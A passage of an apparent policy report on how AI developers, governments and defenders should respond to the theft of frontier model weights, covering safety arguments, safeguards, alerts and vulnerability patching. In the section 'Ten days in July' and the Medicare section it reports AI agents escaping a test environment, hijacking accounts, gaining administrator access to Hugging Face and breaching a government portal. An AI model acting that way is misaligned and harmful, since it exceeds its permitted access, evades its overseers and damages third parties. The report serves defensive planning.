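A developer that filtered its training data can therefore count on some delay against a thief who lacks the data or the skill to undo the filtering, such as a criminal group or somebody who downloads a leaked copy. A state with a biological weapons programme probably has both. Filtering is also unlikely to help much against hacking, because it is hard to remove what a hacker needs to know without removing the programming knowledge that customers pay for. Filtering has to be done before a model is trained, so after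 a theft the developer can only look up what it left out and use its own copy to measure how quickly further training puts it back.

### How the safety argument fails

Safety arguments usually combine several layers of protection. Suppose that classifiers stop 95% of attempts to get help with a weapon, account checks stop 80% of the rest, and monitoring catches half of what remains. Then 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.5%, of attempts succeed. But each layer works only if the attacker has to use the developer's service. A thief who runs the model elsewhere faces none of them, and adding a fourth layer of the same kind would not help.

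In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic considered the risk that people with limited resources might use its models to obtain chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards it listed for its better-protected models were real-time classifiers, repairs for jailbreaks (inputs that get past the safeguards), a search for widely available jailbreaks, manual vetting of users exempt from the classifiers, and controls against the theft of weights. It rated the remaining risk "very low but not negligible". None of these safeguards protects a stolen copy, because the theft controls have already failed and the others are missing.

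Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe three kinds of argument that developers typically rely on, and a theft affects each differently:

- **The model lacks the dangerous ability.** This can survive a theft, if the thief cannot easily add the ability. Filtering helps here.
- **Controls prevent harm even though the ability exists.** This no longer applies to the copy.
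- **The model is unlikely to attempt harm.** This holds only until the thief retrains it.

The developer has to mark every claim in its safety argument that assumes the weights are secret. If the remaining argument rests mostly on the hope that the thief has too few chips, the developer should say so plainly. It may also argue that the marginal risk is small because equally capable open-weight models are available, but this argument needs the side-by-side tests from the first estimate and no longer holds if the thief improves the model.

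Some assumptions about secrecy are hard to spot because they look like judgements about likelihood. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, explains that the weapons scenario that worried the company involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than a theft to cause this. That reasoning is sensible if the thief is a spy service that keeps the model to itself, but a public leak would give large numbers of people access to an unguarded model, which Anthropic had treated as unlikely.

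An assumption failed on a smaller scale at Anthropic, whose biological classifiers did not run on contractors' traffic for eleven months. The company issued its February rating during that period, apparently without knowing about the gap. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic later raised its estimate of this risk, though to no higher than "low". The revised assessment came out in August, four months after the gap ended in April. That delay may be tolerable when the developer has already closed the gap, but after a theft, the thief could be using the model the whole time.

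### What the published frameworks require

Anthropic's policy explicitly covers the risk of theft, but not what to do after a theft. Once a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, the policy recommends that a frontier developer make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, either by using its products or "via theft of model weights". It suggests security roughly at RAND's SL4 for models that could replace scarce experts in designing new weapons, or largely automate AI research.

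These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following all of them alone. It expects to keep meeting the recommendation on known weapons but does not guarantee that it will.

Anthropic's policy has no clause on what follows a theft. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and an additional analysis when a significantly more capable or riskier model goes into use. If it confirmed a theft a week after publishing a report, it could wait nearly six months to publish a revised argument and still meet this schedule. By then, an open-weight model might have caught up with the stolen one in general ability. Anthropic would probably publish sooner, but the policy does not require it to.

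OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) also treat weight security mainly as a precaution for when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. Google DeepMind matches its thresholds to RAND's security levels because anyone who obtains the weights can remove the safeguards. It also aims to inform governments if a model past a threshold poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. A theft could easily create such a risk, so this clause comes closest to a rule for the aftermath. Otherwise, both documents focus on prevention and give little guidance on what to do with a safety argument whose main assumption has failed.

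The European Union's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI (2025) is clearer. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For each covered model, a signatory must submit a report that explains why the model's risks are acceptable and names foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. If the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation, it must update the report. The theft of a frontier model would almost certainly meet this test, since the original report will have relied on security and on safeguards around the model. If the risks are no longer acceptable, the developer must act, for example by restricting or withdrawing the model. The Code does not explain how a developer could show that the risks are acceptable when somebody else is running the model.

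AI companies' safety frameworks are vague about more than theft. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, for an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, was 34%. Many commitments were so loosely worded that outsiders could not predict what a company would do. In California, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but this penalty doesn't cover its response to a theft if the framework makes no commitments about theft. Companies could fix this with little effort by listing a confirmed theft as a trigger for an extra risk analysis, due within perhaps two weeks.

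### Repairing the live service

White-box access can help an attacker prepare adversarial inputs that may also work on the developer's live model and its close relatives. The developer should therefore treat its service as more vulnerable from the day of the theft, even before it detects any such inputs in its traffic.

Changing secrets is the easiest repair. Configuration files and code often contain passwords, access keys and the addresses of internal systems. The developer can replace these in hours or days, with some risk of breaking things, but it cannot replace a training method that the thief has learned. If the developer trained the model on internal documents that contained passwords, it should replace those passwords too, since the model may have memorised them.

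New classifiers take longer to build. They are urgent if the thief took the old ones, but worth having in any case. The developer has the same weights as the thief, so it can look for weaknesses in the model and train the new classifiers on what it finds. This takes specialist staff away from other work, probably for weeks. Stricter classifiers also block more legitimate requests. If a service handles 100 million requests a day and the rate of false alarms rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, they will block about 400,000 more legitimate requests a day. The old classifiers should keep running until the new ones have passed their tests, because a filter with a known weakness is better than none.

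The developer also has to find out where else it uses the stolen model, because AI companies use some of their models to protect others. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic has monitored its internal traffic with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, and it uses a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, to rewrite some of Fable 5's output to make distillation harder. Someone who stole Opus 4.8's weights could study what one of Anthropic's own monitors misses. Replacing a monitor is easier than replacing a product, since no customer depends on it.

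Retraining the live model offers limited protection. A little fine-tuning leaves most of the weights almost unchanged, so many of the thief's prepared inputs may still work. A new model trained from scratch would have less in common with the stolen one, but training it takes months and costs as much as any other new model. Most developers would sensibly wait for the successor they were already building. By Raschka's dates, only 84 days separated Anthropic's Fable 5 from Fable 5.1.

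Replacing the stolen model works only if the successor is different enough. Developers save money by starting a new version from an old one's weights, or by training small models on a large model's answers, and weaknesses may carry over. After a theft, the developer should test every planned successor on the inputs the thief is likely to use, and stop reusing the parts that fail. That could mean throwing away months of training. A company under commercial pressure will be tempted to decide that the similarity is acceptable, so people outside the product team should probably make that decision.

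### The RSA comparison

The security company RSA faced a similar problem in 2011. It sold SecurID tokens, small devices that displayed a new login code every minute or so. Each token calculated its codes from a secret number called a seed, and the customer's server used the same seed to check them. An attacker with a token's seed and a few other details could produce valid codes without the token.

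On March 17, 2011, RSA announced that intruders had taken information about SecurID. It did not say publicly that they had the seeds used to generate the tokens' login codes, though former employees confirmed this to *Wired* ten years later. At first, RSA mainly advised customers to strengthen their other defences. Attackers then used the stolen information against Lockheed Martin, a defence company, which said it had stopped them. On June 6, 81 days after the announcement, RSA offered many of its customers new tokens. About 40 million tokens were then in use, and RSA's parent company, EMC, set aside $66 million for the response.

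Replacing the tokens worked because each customer's server then stopped accepting the old seeds, which made every stolen copy useless. Replacing an AI developer's access keys has the same effect. Replacing the model can partly do the same for prepared inputs, which work only while the developer runs a model that responds to them. The delay at RSA is a warning that a developer leaves its customers exposed if it waits for proof of an attack before replacing its keys and classifiers.

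RSA could make the stolen secret useless, but an AI developer can do this only for stolen material that depends on the developer's own service. The weights themselves work without any server's approval, so the developer cannot make them useless.

### Whether to withdraw the model

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) is an early plan for pulling back a model that turns out to be dangerous after release. Most work at the time concentrated on testing models before release. The paper proposes that developers prepare five kinds of measure: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people can use the model, limits on its features, bans on certain uses, and shutdown.

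None of these measures can affect a stolen copy. A developer can fine-tune a dangerous ability out of its own model, but the thief keeps the old version. Even the most drastic option, destroying the model and everything associated with it, removes only the developer's files. O'Brien, Ee and Williams recognized this limit. They wrote the plan for models behind an API, called the restrictions largely unenforceable for open-source models, and made keeping control of access their first recommendation to developers.

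The plan is still useful for the live service, and one of its scenarios resembles the present problem. The weights of one company's model leak, and people use them to prepare attacks on a different company's more capable model. The second company's filters catch some of the attacks, but it cannot fix the weaknesses fast enough. It decides against keeping the service open to approved customers, because attackers could break into their accounts. Instead, it withdraws the model, uses the leaked one to train better detection, tests the result and restores the service. The scenario is invented, so it is not evidence that this would work, but it shows why developers other than the victim may have to act.

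The best reason to withdraw the developer's own service is that ready-made inputs that defeat the safeguards could spread online. People who lack the chips to run the model themselves could then most easily use it without safeguards through that service. Withdrawing it would close that route, at least until a hosting company offers a modified copy. If working attacks appear faster than the developer can block them, it should probably suspend the service.

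Otherwise, withdrawing the model does little about the theft. If a foreign intelligence service has the only stolen copy, withdrawal leaves that service as the only user outside the company. Defenders who were using the model to find and fix flaws in their own software lose it just when there is a case for giving them wider access. If the weights are already public, people determined to misuse the model can run it themselves if they have enough computing power. Customers may also move to a competitor's model with weaker safeguards.

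Withdrawal also becomes more disruptive the longer a model has been in use. O'Brien, Ee and Williams mention two early cases, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, withdrawn after 16 hours, and Meta's science model Galactica, withdrawn after three days. Hardly anybody depended on either. A frontier model in late 2026 may be part of thousands of companies' software, and a sudden shutdown could interrupt services that people need for their safety. Developers can reduce this disruption by arranging fallbacks beforehand, such as an older model that takes over automatically for hospitals and emergency services. The older model should not be closely related to the stolen one, or the same inputs may defeat its safeguards too.

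If the model has not been released, no customers depend on it, so a delay costs the developer revenue but doesn't disrupt anyone's work. A short delay makes sense if the safety argument for the release relied on the weights being secret, since the developer needs time to rewrite the argument and build new classifiers. A long delay mostly benefits the thief, because it keeps the model from defenders. The developer could give selected defenders access during the delay, as Anthropic did, for other reasons, with Mythos Preview.

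For a model already on sale, partial restrictions are usually a better first step than withdrawal. The developer could require identity checks for long unattended runs, or temporarily turn off help with advanced virology, without restricting ordinary programming and writing. If it does suspend the whole service, it should announce the conditions for restoring it, such as outside testers failing to get past the new classifiers in a week of trying. Otherwise, the date will probably depend on pressure from customers.

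## Alerting governments and other developers

While the developer repairs its own service, people outside the company still assume that only the developer has the model. These include the people who could identify the thief, find a second victim or refuse the thief computing power, and they need different facts at different times.

### Who needs to know, and in what order

The developer should alert its home government first, within hours of confirming the theft. The alert should include the estimate of what the stolen model can do and the best guess about who has it. Intelligence agencies can compare the intruder's methods with cases that no company has seen, so they may be able to turn that guess into a firm attribution. They may also be learning for the first time that the model exists. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*,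 a 2025 opinion piece, calls it a strategic failure if American leaders learn of a powerful internal model only after someone has stolen it and used it against the country.

The victim should alert other frontier developers next, preferably on the same day. They need details they can check against their own logs and systems: the network addresses that received the data, the accounts and malware the intruder used, and any flaw in shared software. A thief who got into one laboratory has probably tried the others, and one of them may still be losing data. These details become outdated quickly, because a competent intruder changes servers and tools once the victim reacts. The supplier of any exploited software needs the same details, since its other customers have the same flaw.

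Cloud companies and model hubs need a way to recognise the stolen model. The developer can give them checksums of the stolen files on the first day and tests for altered copies later. If a cloud company hosted the files, the developer should call it at the same time as the government, because the intruder may have come through the company's systems and may still be in them.

Developers can easily forget to alert foreign governments, even though a model stolen in California can be used against a hospital in Leeds. The home government will usually want to tell its allies itself, and it has secure lines for this. The developer should agree on a deadline with the home government, and contact the allied governments directly if the deadline is missed.

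If someone has posted the weights on a public hub, the developer should depart from the usual order and alert the hub first, because people will make more copies the longer the weights stay online.

### The first alert and the later one

The table drafts two alerts to a government about an invented theft.

| Subject | First alert, day 1 | Later alert, day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| What the intruder took | Known: 2 terabytes left our storage between November 2 and 9. Sizes and checksums match the finished weights of a model due out in March. Assumed: the intruder also has our training code. | Known: the intruder took the weights and the software that runs them. Complete logs show no access to the training code. |
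| What the model can do | Known: it got through 9 of 20 simulated networks in our tests. Assumed: the thief can remove its refusals within days. | Known: after harmful fine-tuning, our own copy gets through 12. The best open-weight model, after the same fine-tuning, gets through 7. |
| Who has it | Assumed, with low confidence: a state service, because the intruder used two zero-days. | Assumed, with moderate confidence: the same, because two agencies matched the tools to earlier intrusions. Not known: whether anyone else has a copy. |
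| What the holder can run | Not known. Assumed: at least two servers. | Assumed: several hundred servers, if the agencies are right about the holder. |
| How the intruder got in | Known: through a contractor's account and a flaw in our package server. Not known: whether the intruder is still inside. | Known: we closed both routes on day 2, and the supplier released a patch on day 9. |
| What we ask of you | Search for the attached addresses. Do not publish. Expect an update tomorrow. | Warn telephone companies and government networks. Publish the attached summary on day 16. |

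An alert should include the reason for each assumption about the thief, so that a recipient with better information can correct it. It should also state any doubt in the same sentence as the claim, because people tend to drop separate confidence labels when they pass a message on. For example, an official who reads "state service, low confidence" on a separate line may tell a minister that a foreign government stole the weights.

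Only governments need the information in all six rows. Other developers need to know only how the intruder got in and what to search for, and cloud companies need only the checksums and a phone number.

The developer should send alerts over a system that the intruder cannot have reached. According to OpenAI, AI agents that had escaped from one of its tests got into the internal messaging platform of Hugging Face, a model hub, in July 2026. The agents might have seen any alert that staff discussed there. A phone call is safer if the developer collected the numbers before the theft.

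### The channels in December 2026

No single US agency handles every part of the response to stolen weights. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates the crime and can seize servers. The National Security Agency (NSA) knows the most about foreign hackers. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can warn hospitals, power companies and other likely targets. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre, is best placed to check the developer's estimate of what the model can do. A developer should call at least the FBI and CISA on the first day and specifically ask for CAISI's testers, because an ordinary cybercrime desk may treat the incident as ordinary data theft.

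When a developer reports a theft, the government may already have had access to the model. Under an executive order of June 2, 2026, developers can voluntarily give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for 30 days before release, and the NSA's director leads the work of defining which models count, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). CAISI had already signed voluntary agreements for early access with several developers. If a thief takes a model during those 30 days, government testers may have their own results, but they are less likely to have seen a model stolen three months before release. The order also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which would be a natural place to report any flaw that let the intruder in.

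Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has led a White House AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force since October (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The task force told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). That instruction was mainly about models that misbehave, so it may not cover theft by people. A developer should report a theft anyway, because Clayton oversees the agencies most likely to know who the thief is.

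The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the leaders of six AI companies signed with President Trump on September 29, does not appear to cover theft. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of controls: monitoring of models' abilities and alignment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a board committee. None deals with stolen weights or with warning anyone about them. The Accord is also voluntary. But the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they could use one of those meetings to agree on how to notify each other of a theft.

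In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) handles serious intrusions, while AISI has the expertise to judge the model. The European Union's AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models, but national cyber agencies would mostly be responsible for hunting for an intruder. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must report a serious security breach, including a theft of weights, to the AI Office within five days of learning of it. California allows 15 days and requires developers to report stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. Both deadlines are too long for a developer that could send a useful alert on the first day.

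Developers can reach each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023 by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its members agreed in March 2025 to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. The forum is probably the quickest way to reach several competitors at once, because the contacts and legal terms already exist, but the victim has to contact non-members directly.

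Banks and power companies have information sharing and analysis centres, which pass warnings around a whole industry. A Cipher Brief contributor wanted one for AI, along with a lead federal agency and classified briefings for developers. The U.S. government's *2025 AI Action Plan* adopted the idea of a centre and put the Department of Homeland Security in charge. A response plan shouldn't depend on such a centre until it has handled a real incident. Classified briefings also need preparation, because if nobody at the developer has a security clearance, the government may know who the thief is but be unable to tell the developer.

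### Ten days in July

The Hugging Face incident is the best-documented recent test of how AI companies warn each other. OpenAI was running its models on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, when they broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face to look for the answers. Although this was not a theft of frontier weights, the two companies had to work out that they were investigating the same intruder, and a developer whose weights have been stolen may have the same problem.

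OpenAI's technical report gives most of the dates:

- **July 11:** The agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers for the first time. In under 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several of its computing clusters.
- **July 16:** Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken in. It did not know whose.
- **July 17:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected its data.
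- **July 19:** A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to strange activity on its own systems. Staff saw no link to Hugging Face.
- **July 20:** OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account, and got in touch. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. It had also found the name of one of OpenAI's servers in its own evidence.
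- **July 21:** OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the evidence, nine days after the first commands. By that account, almost all the delay was a failure to notice, though a press report relayed by James (2026) in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* made it sound like reluctance. The account is OpenAI's own, but Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation.

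*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs in the preceding weeks. The agents had been hijacking Hugging Face accounts and probing the site since May, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026). On July 4, they overloaded Artifactory, a server that OpenAI uses to store software packages. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI then revoked the stolen credentials, fixed the flaw and told the software's supplier. Within four days the agents had found another way to communicate. OpenAI did not trace the activity far enough to warn Hugging Face that it was under attack.

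The first public alert, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), was good in most respects. It listed what the intruder had reached, said that the company was still checking whether customers' data was affected, and told users to replace their access tokens. It described the model behind the attack as unknown instead of guessing, which was wise given that the culprit was a customer. But it included no server names or addresses. If Hugging Face had already found OpenAI's server name by July 17, giving it to the customer who called that day could have revealed the source of the attack three days sooner.

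Two companies can compare the credentials they have found without revealing much. Each runs its credentials through a hash function, which turns any text into a short code, and they then compare codes. Matching codes mean that both hold the same credential. Nobody can realistically work backwards from the code to a long random key. Hashing protects server names less well, because an outsider can hash millions of likely names and look for a match, so companies should share server names, even hashed, only with people they trust.

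The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face had also reported the break-in to law enforcement. The FBI declined to comment, according to Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* According to the public record, staff at the two companies made the connection by comparing credentials. A developer should report a theft to the police but should not wait for them to connect it to other cases.

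Hugging Face also had trouble getting AI help to analyse its logs, a problem that will affect anyone who receives an alert. It had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse, but the safeguards on commercial models blocked its requests because logs of an attack look much like an attack. It used the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead. A developer that asks others to search their logs should offer them access to a model whose safeguards allow this work, or recipients should have an open-weight model ready.

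### The Medicare portal and the broken cryptography

The Australian government waited much longer than Hugging Face did to learn of a breach. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (*Information Age*, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

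A delay like that would defeat the purpose of an alert about stolen weights, because much of the thief's lead could be over before the warning arrived. The case also suggests that a developer that gives late notice can lose a foreign government's goodwill, even when little damage has occurred. The developer will need that goodwill if it later asks that government to search data centres or arrest someone.

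The cryptography disclosure of December 2026 went better, at least in private. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They withheld the methods and said the weaknesses did not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The US briefed Britain's NCSC, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

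The companies said they had reported the weaknesses "promptly", but they also withheld the exact discovery dates, so outsiders cannot check this.

The public communication was more confused. On November 30, Anthropic said that its models had found a theoretical attack on encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Outside cryptographers judged the attack impractical. On December 2, the NSA called for encryption upgrades to speed up immediately, citing private disclosures by AI companies. The same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even security experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, and by Saturday an American official was assuring people that they did not need to hoard food.

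After a theft, the developer and the government should agree on one public statement before either comments publicly. The statement should cover how serious the danger is and what readers should do. Advice was easy to give in the cryptography announcement because organisations could move to standards that already existed. An announcement about the theft of a powerful hacking model would need equally concrete advice, such as a list of software to patch first.

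The two companies could also take time to negotiate the wording because, as far as anyone has said, nobody else had their discoveries. A developer whose model has been stolen lacks that advantage, since the thief can use the model during the negotiations.

### What recipients can do

The quickest useful response to an alert is to search for the same intruder. Other developers, and the contractors and cloud companies that several developers share, can check their logs within a day. Finding a second victim makes attribution easier, because the intruder may have been careless in only one of the two networks. It also changes the estimate of what the thief can do, for instance if one company lost weights and the other lost training code.

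Governments and cloud companies can also try to deny computing power to whoever holds the stolen weights. Officials can tighten checks on exports of AI chips, and cloud companies can look for new customers who rent unusually large servers and pay through companies with no visible business. A small hacking operation may need only two rented servers, though, and no plausible checks will catch every rental that small. A holder that wants a thousand servers is easier to spot, unless it is a state that already owns them.

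Sanctions and criminal charges take months and won't bring the weights back, but they can make the next theft less attractive. The US charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking in May 2014, and in September 2015 the two countries' presidents agreed not to support that kind of theft. FireEye, an American security company, found in 2016 that break-ins by China-based groups had been falling since the middle of 2014. It credited both American pressure and reforms inside the Chinese military, so it is uncertain how much the pressure achieved. A government could also privately warn whoever holds the stolen weights that it will hold them responsible for any attack made with the model, even if a proxy carries it out. This warning may be more useful than sanctions or charges, because the holder can still decide how to use the model.

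Direct action against the stolen copy makes the most sense when a criminal group holds it. Police can seize rented servers and arrest people, and a group that has not yet sold the weights may have few backups. Against a state, the options are mainly sabotage and force.

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario written as a forecast and published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues in April 2025, describes such a case. In early 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, the best model of an invented American company called OpenBrain. An AI system that monitors traffic detects an unusual transfer, and the company's leaders tell the White House. The government adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team, and the president authorises cyberattacks on the Chinese laboratory. The attacks do little immediate damage because China has already moved much of its computing to a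 site without outside connections. Both countries reposition forces around Taiwan while the laboratory works to get Agent-2 running.

That failure is plausible, although an invented story can't show what would really happen. A state that plans to steal a model can harden its own data centres first, and it needs only one offline backup of the weights to keep the model after a successful attack. Sabotage might still delay the state by weeks, which would help if defenders used the time. It is much harder to judge whether that delay is worth a military crisis, and the developer should not make that decision. The developer should give the government an honest estimate, including the possibility that it has blamed the wrong state.

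### How early, and how widely

Investigators often prefer silence because a thief who learns that the theft has been discovered may wipe servers, change tools or sell the weights sooner. If the copying is still under way, the developer should cut the connection immediately, even though the intruder will notice, because the rest of the files could be taken within another day. If the copying is complete and investigators are close to identifying a server, a short silence may be worthwhile. The developer should agree to a fixed limit, perhaps three days, and insist on warning other laboratories privately in the meantime, because the benefit of their searches probably outweighs the risk of tipping off the thief.

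An alert is more likely to leak the more organisations receive it. Suppose that each organisation has a 2% chance of leaking it in the first week, independently of the others. With 10 recipients, the chance of at least one leak is about 18%. With 50, it is about 64%. The 2% is a guess, but a developer that warns 50 organisations should assume that journalists will have the alert within days and should have a public statement ready. The alert should also omit anything that would help a second attacker, such as details of an unfixed flaw.

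A capability assessment can also do harm if it reaches the wrong people. Readers learn from it exactly what the model is useful for, and a government that receives one may decide that it wants a copy of the model too. Close allies can have the full results, but other governments mostly need to know which of their systems are at risk and how to protect them.

The commercial objection to sharing details of a theft is weaker than it looks, though it is probably the one companies will feel most strongly. Rivals could use news of the theft to win customers, and some technical details are valuable to them. The size of the weight files, for instance, reveals roughly how large the model is, which developers of closed models often keep secret. Google, Amazon and Microsoft rent out servers and also build AI models, so the developer cannot warn cloud companies without warning rivals. It can, however,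 send them checksums without file sizes, or ask an outside security firm to do the comparison. Addresses and malware samples reveal very little about how the developer trains its models, so it has no good commercial reason to withhold them for even a day.

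## Giving defenders a head start

A hospital or a telephone company can do little with an alert about a stolen hacking model unless it also specifies what to fix. The developer can often work that out because it has the same weights as the thief. If the stolen model can find flaws in widely used software, the developer's copy will find many of the same ones, and the software's makers can start repairing them while the thief is still setting up servers.

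### Searching with the same model

A model's answers vary from run to run, so two copies will not find exactly the same flaws. Defenders can compensate by running more scans than the thief. If one scan has a 30% chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that at least one of ten scans finds it is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. Repeated scans also show which flaws are urgent. The thief will probably find a flaw that turns up in nine scans out of ten, and may well miss one that turns up only once. But a thief who fine-tunes the model or connects it to better tools will find some flaws that the developer never saw.

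The developer first has to choose what to scan. If the evidence suggests that a foreign intelligence service stole the weights, it makes sense to begin with the remote-access software, mail servers and network equipment that governments and telephone companies use. After a public leak, the software that runs on the most machines should probably come first.

Someone then has to reproduce each finding on a test machine, because models also report flaws that do not exist. The confirmed flaws need ranking by how many machines they affect, whether an attacker can reach them from the internet, how often the scans find them, and whether the model can turn them into a working attack. The developer reports the worst ones privately to the software's maintainers, ideally with a proposed repair. The maintainers then release a patch, which users have to install.

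The developer can have its own copy of the model attack test networks and record the commands it tries, their order and the traces they leave. Security teams can then search their logs for the same signs. This gives some protection against attacks that exploit unreported flaws, although the thief can change the model's behavior with fine-tuning or new instructions.

The usual timetable for disclosing software flaws is too slow after a theft, because a thief with a working copy of the model will not wait for it. By convention, researchers publish a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). But publishing the details early would help other attackers, and even a patch can reveal the flaw, since open-weight models can already turn some Firefox fixes into attacks. The developer should therefore keep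 the details private, ask maintainers for a faster patch, and tell users which updates to install first.

### What Project Glasswing achieved

Project Glasswing is the best working example of giving defenders a hacking model before attackers have one, although it was not a response to a theft. Anthropic launched it on April 7, 2026, with about 50 partners, including Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation, and offered up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview.

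After a month, the partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Anthropic model.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. One flaw it found was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices. Mythos Preview built an attack using the flaw that could have let a criminal run a convincing fake of a bank's website.

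By May 22, the model had flagged 6,202 flaws in these projects as high or critical in severity. Outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of them and confirmed 1,587 as real, but only 1,094 as high or critical. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 such flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

That was just over six weeks after the launch, about as long as a thief might need to get a stolen copy running. Anthropic sees reason to expect improvement because most of the 90-day windows were still open and it had probably missed some patches. It also admits that its reports were adding work to an overloaded system. A serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

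Later counts look worse. Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, has followed Anthropic's public ledger of findings. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that by November 9 Anthropic had 37,966 findings, had made 7,349 public, and had marked 217 as fixed. Since September it had added nearly 12,000 findings and marked only 15 more as fixed.

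The figure of 217 understates what Glasswing achieved. It cannot include all the partners' repairs to their own software, because Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws. The ledger may also be incomplete. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) points out that in September the ledger showed 202 fixes, while Anthropic's own dashboard showed 421. Even so, the gap between the number of flaws found and the number fixed is far too large for incomplete records to explain.

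Poor ranking makes the overload worse. Among flaws with two severity ratings in the ledger, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity also found 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. After a theft, the developer should send maintainers a short list of tested flaws with draft patches, because thousands of raw findings could bury the few that matter most. It should also pay engineers to help the maintainers.

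Companies that own their code can patch it faster because they don't have to persuade an outside volunteer to do it. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, a scanning tool, used the generally available Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own software.

### Whether the stolen model is needed

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from turning it into a working attack (exploitation). On about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

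The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, published high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities exceeded their 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Glasswing had also greatly increased spending on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. The startup AISLE said even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos.

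The file-transfer program curl was a useful test because its maintainers had already run several AI scanners on its heavily audited code. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it found more than earlier tools had. According to Epoch AI, the model's practical advantage may be that it raises fewer false alarms about flaws and rates their severity more accurately.

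If Epoch AI is right, defenders can start searching for flaws with generally available models on the day of the alert, without waiting for access to the stolen model. The developer's copy is more useful for the next step, working out which known flaws the thief can now exploit. A flaw that defenders had put off repairing because no one could turn it into an attack may become urgent.

### The NSA's tools and WannaCry

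In 2017, defenders had a patch before they were attacked and still suffered badly. The NSA had used EternalBlue, a tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows, for more than five years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained it along with many other NSA tools, published a first batch in August 2016, and offered dozens more for auction in January 2017.

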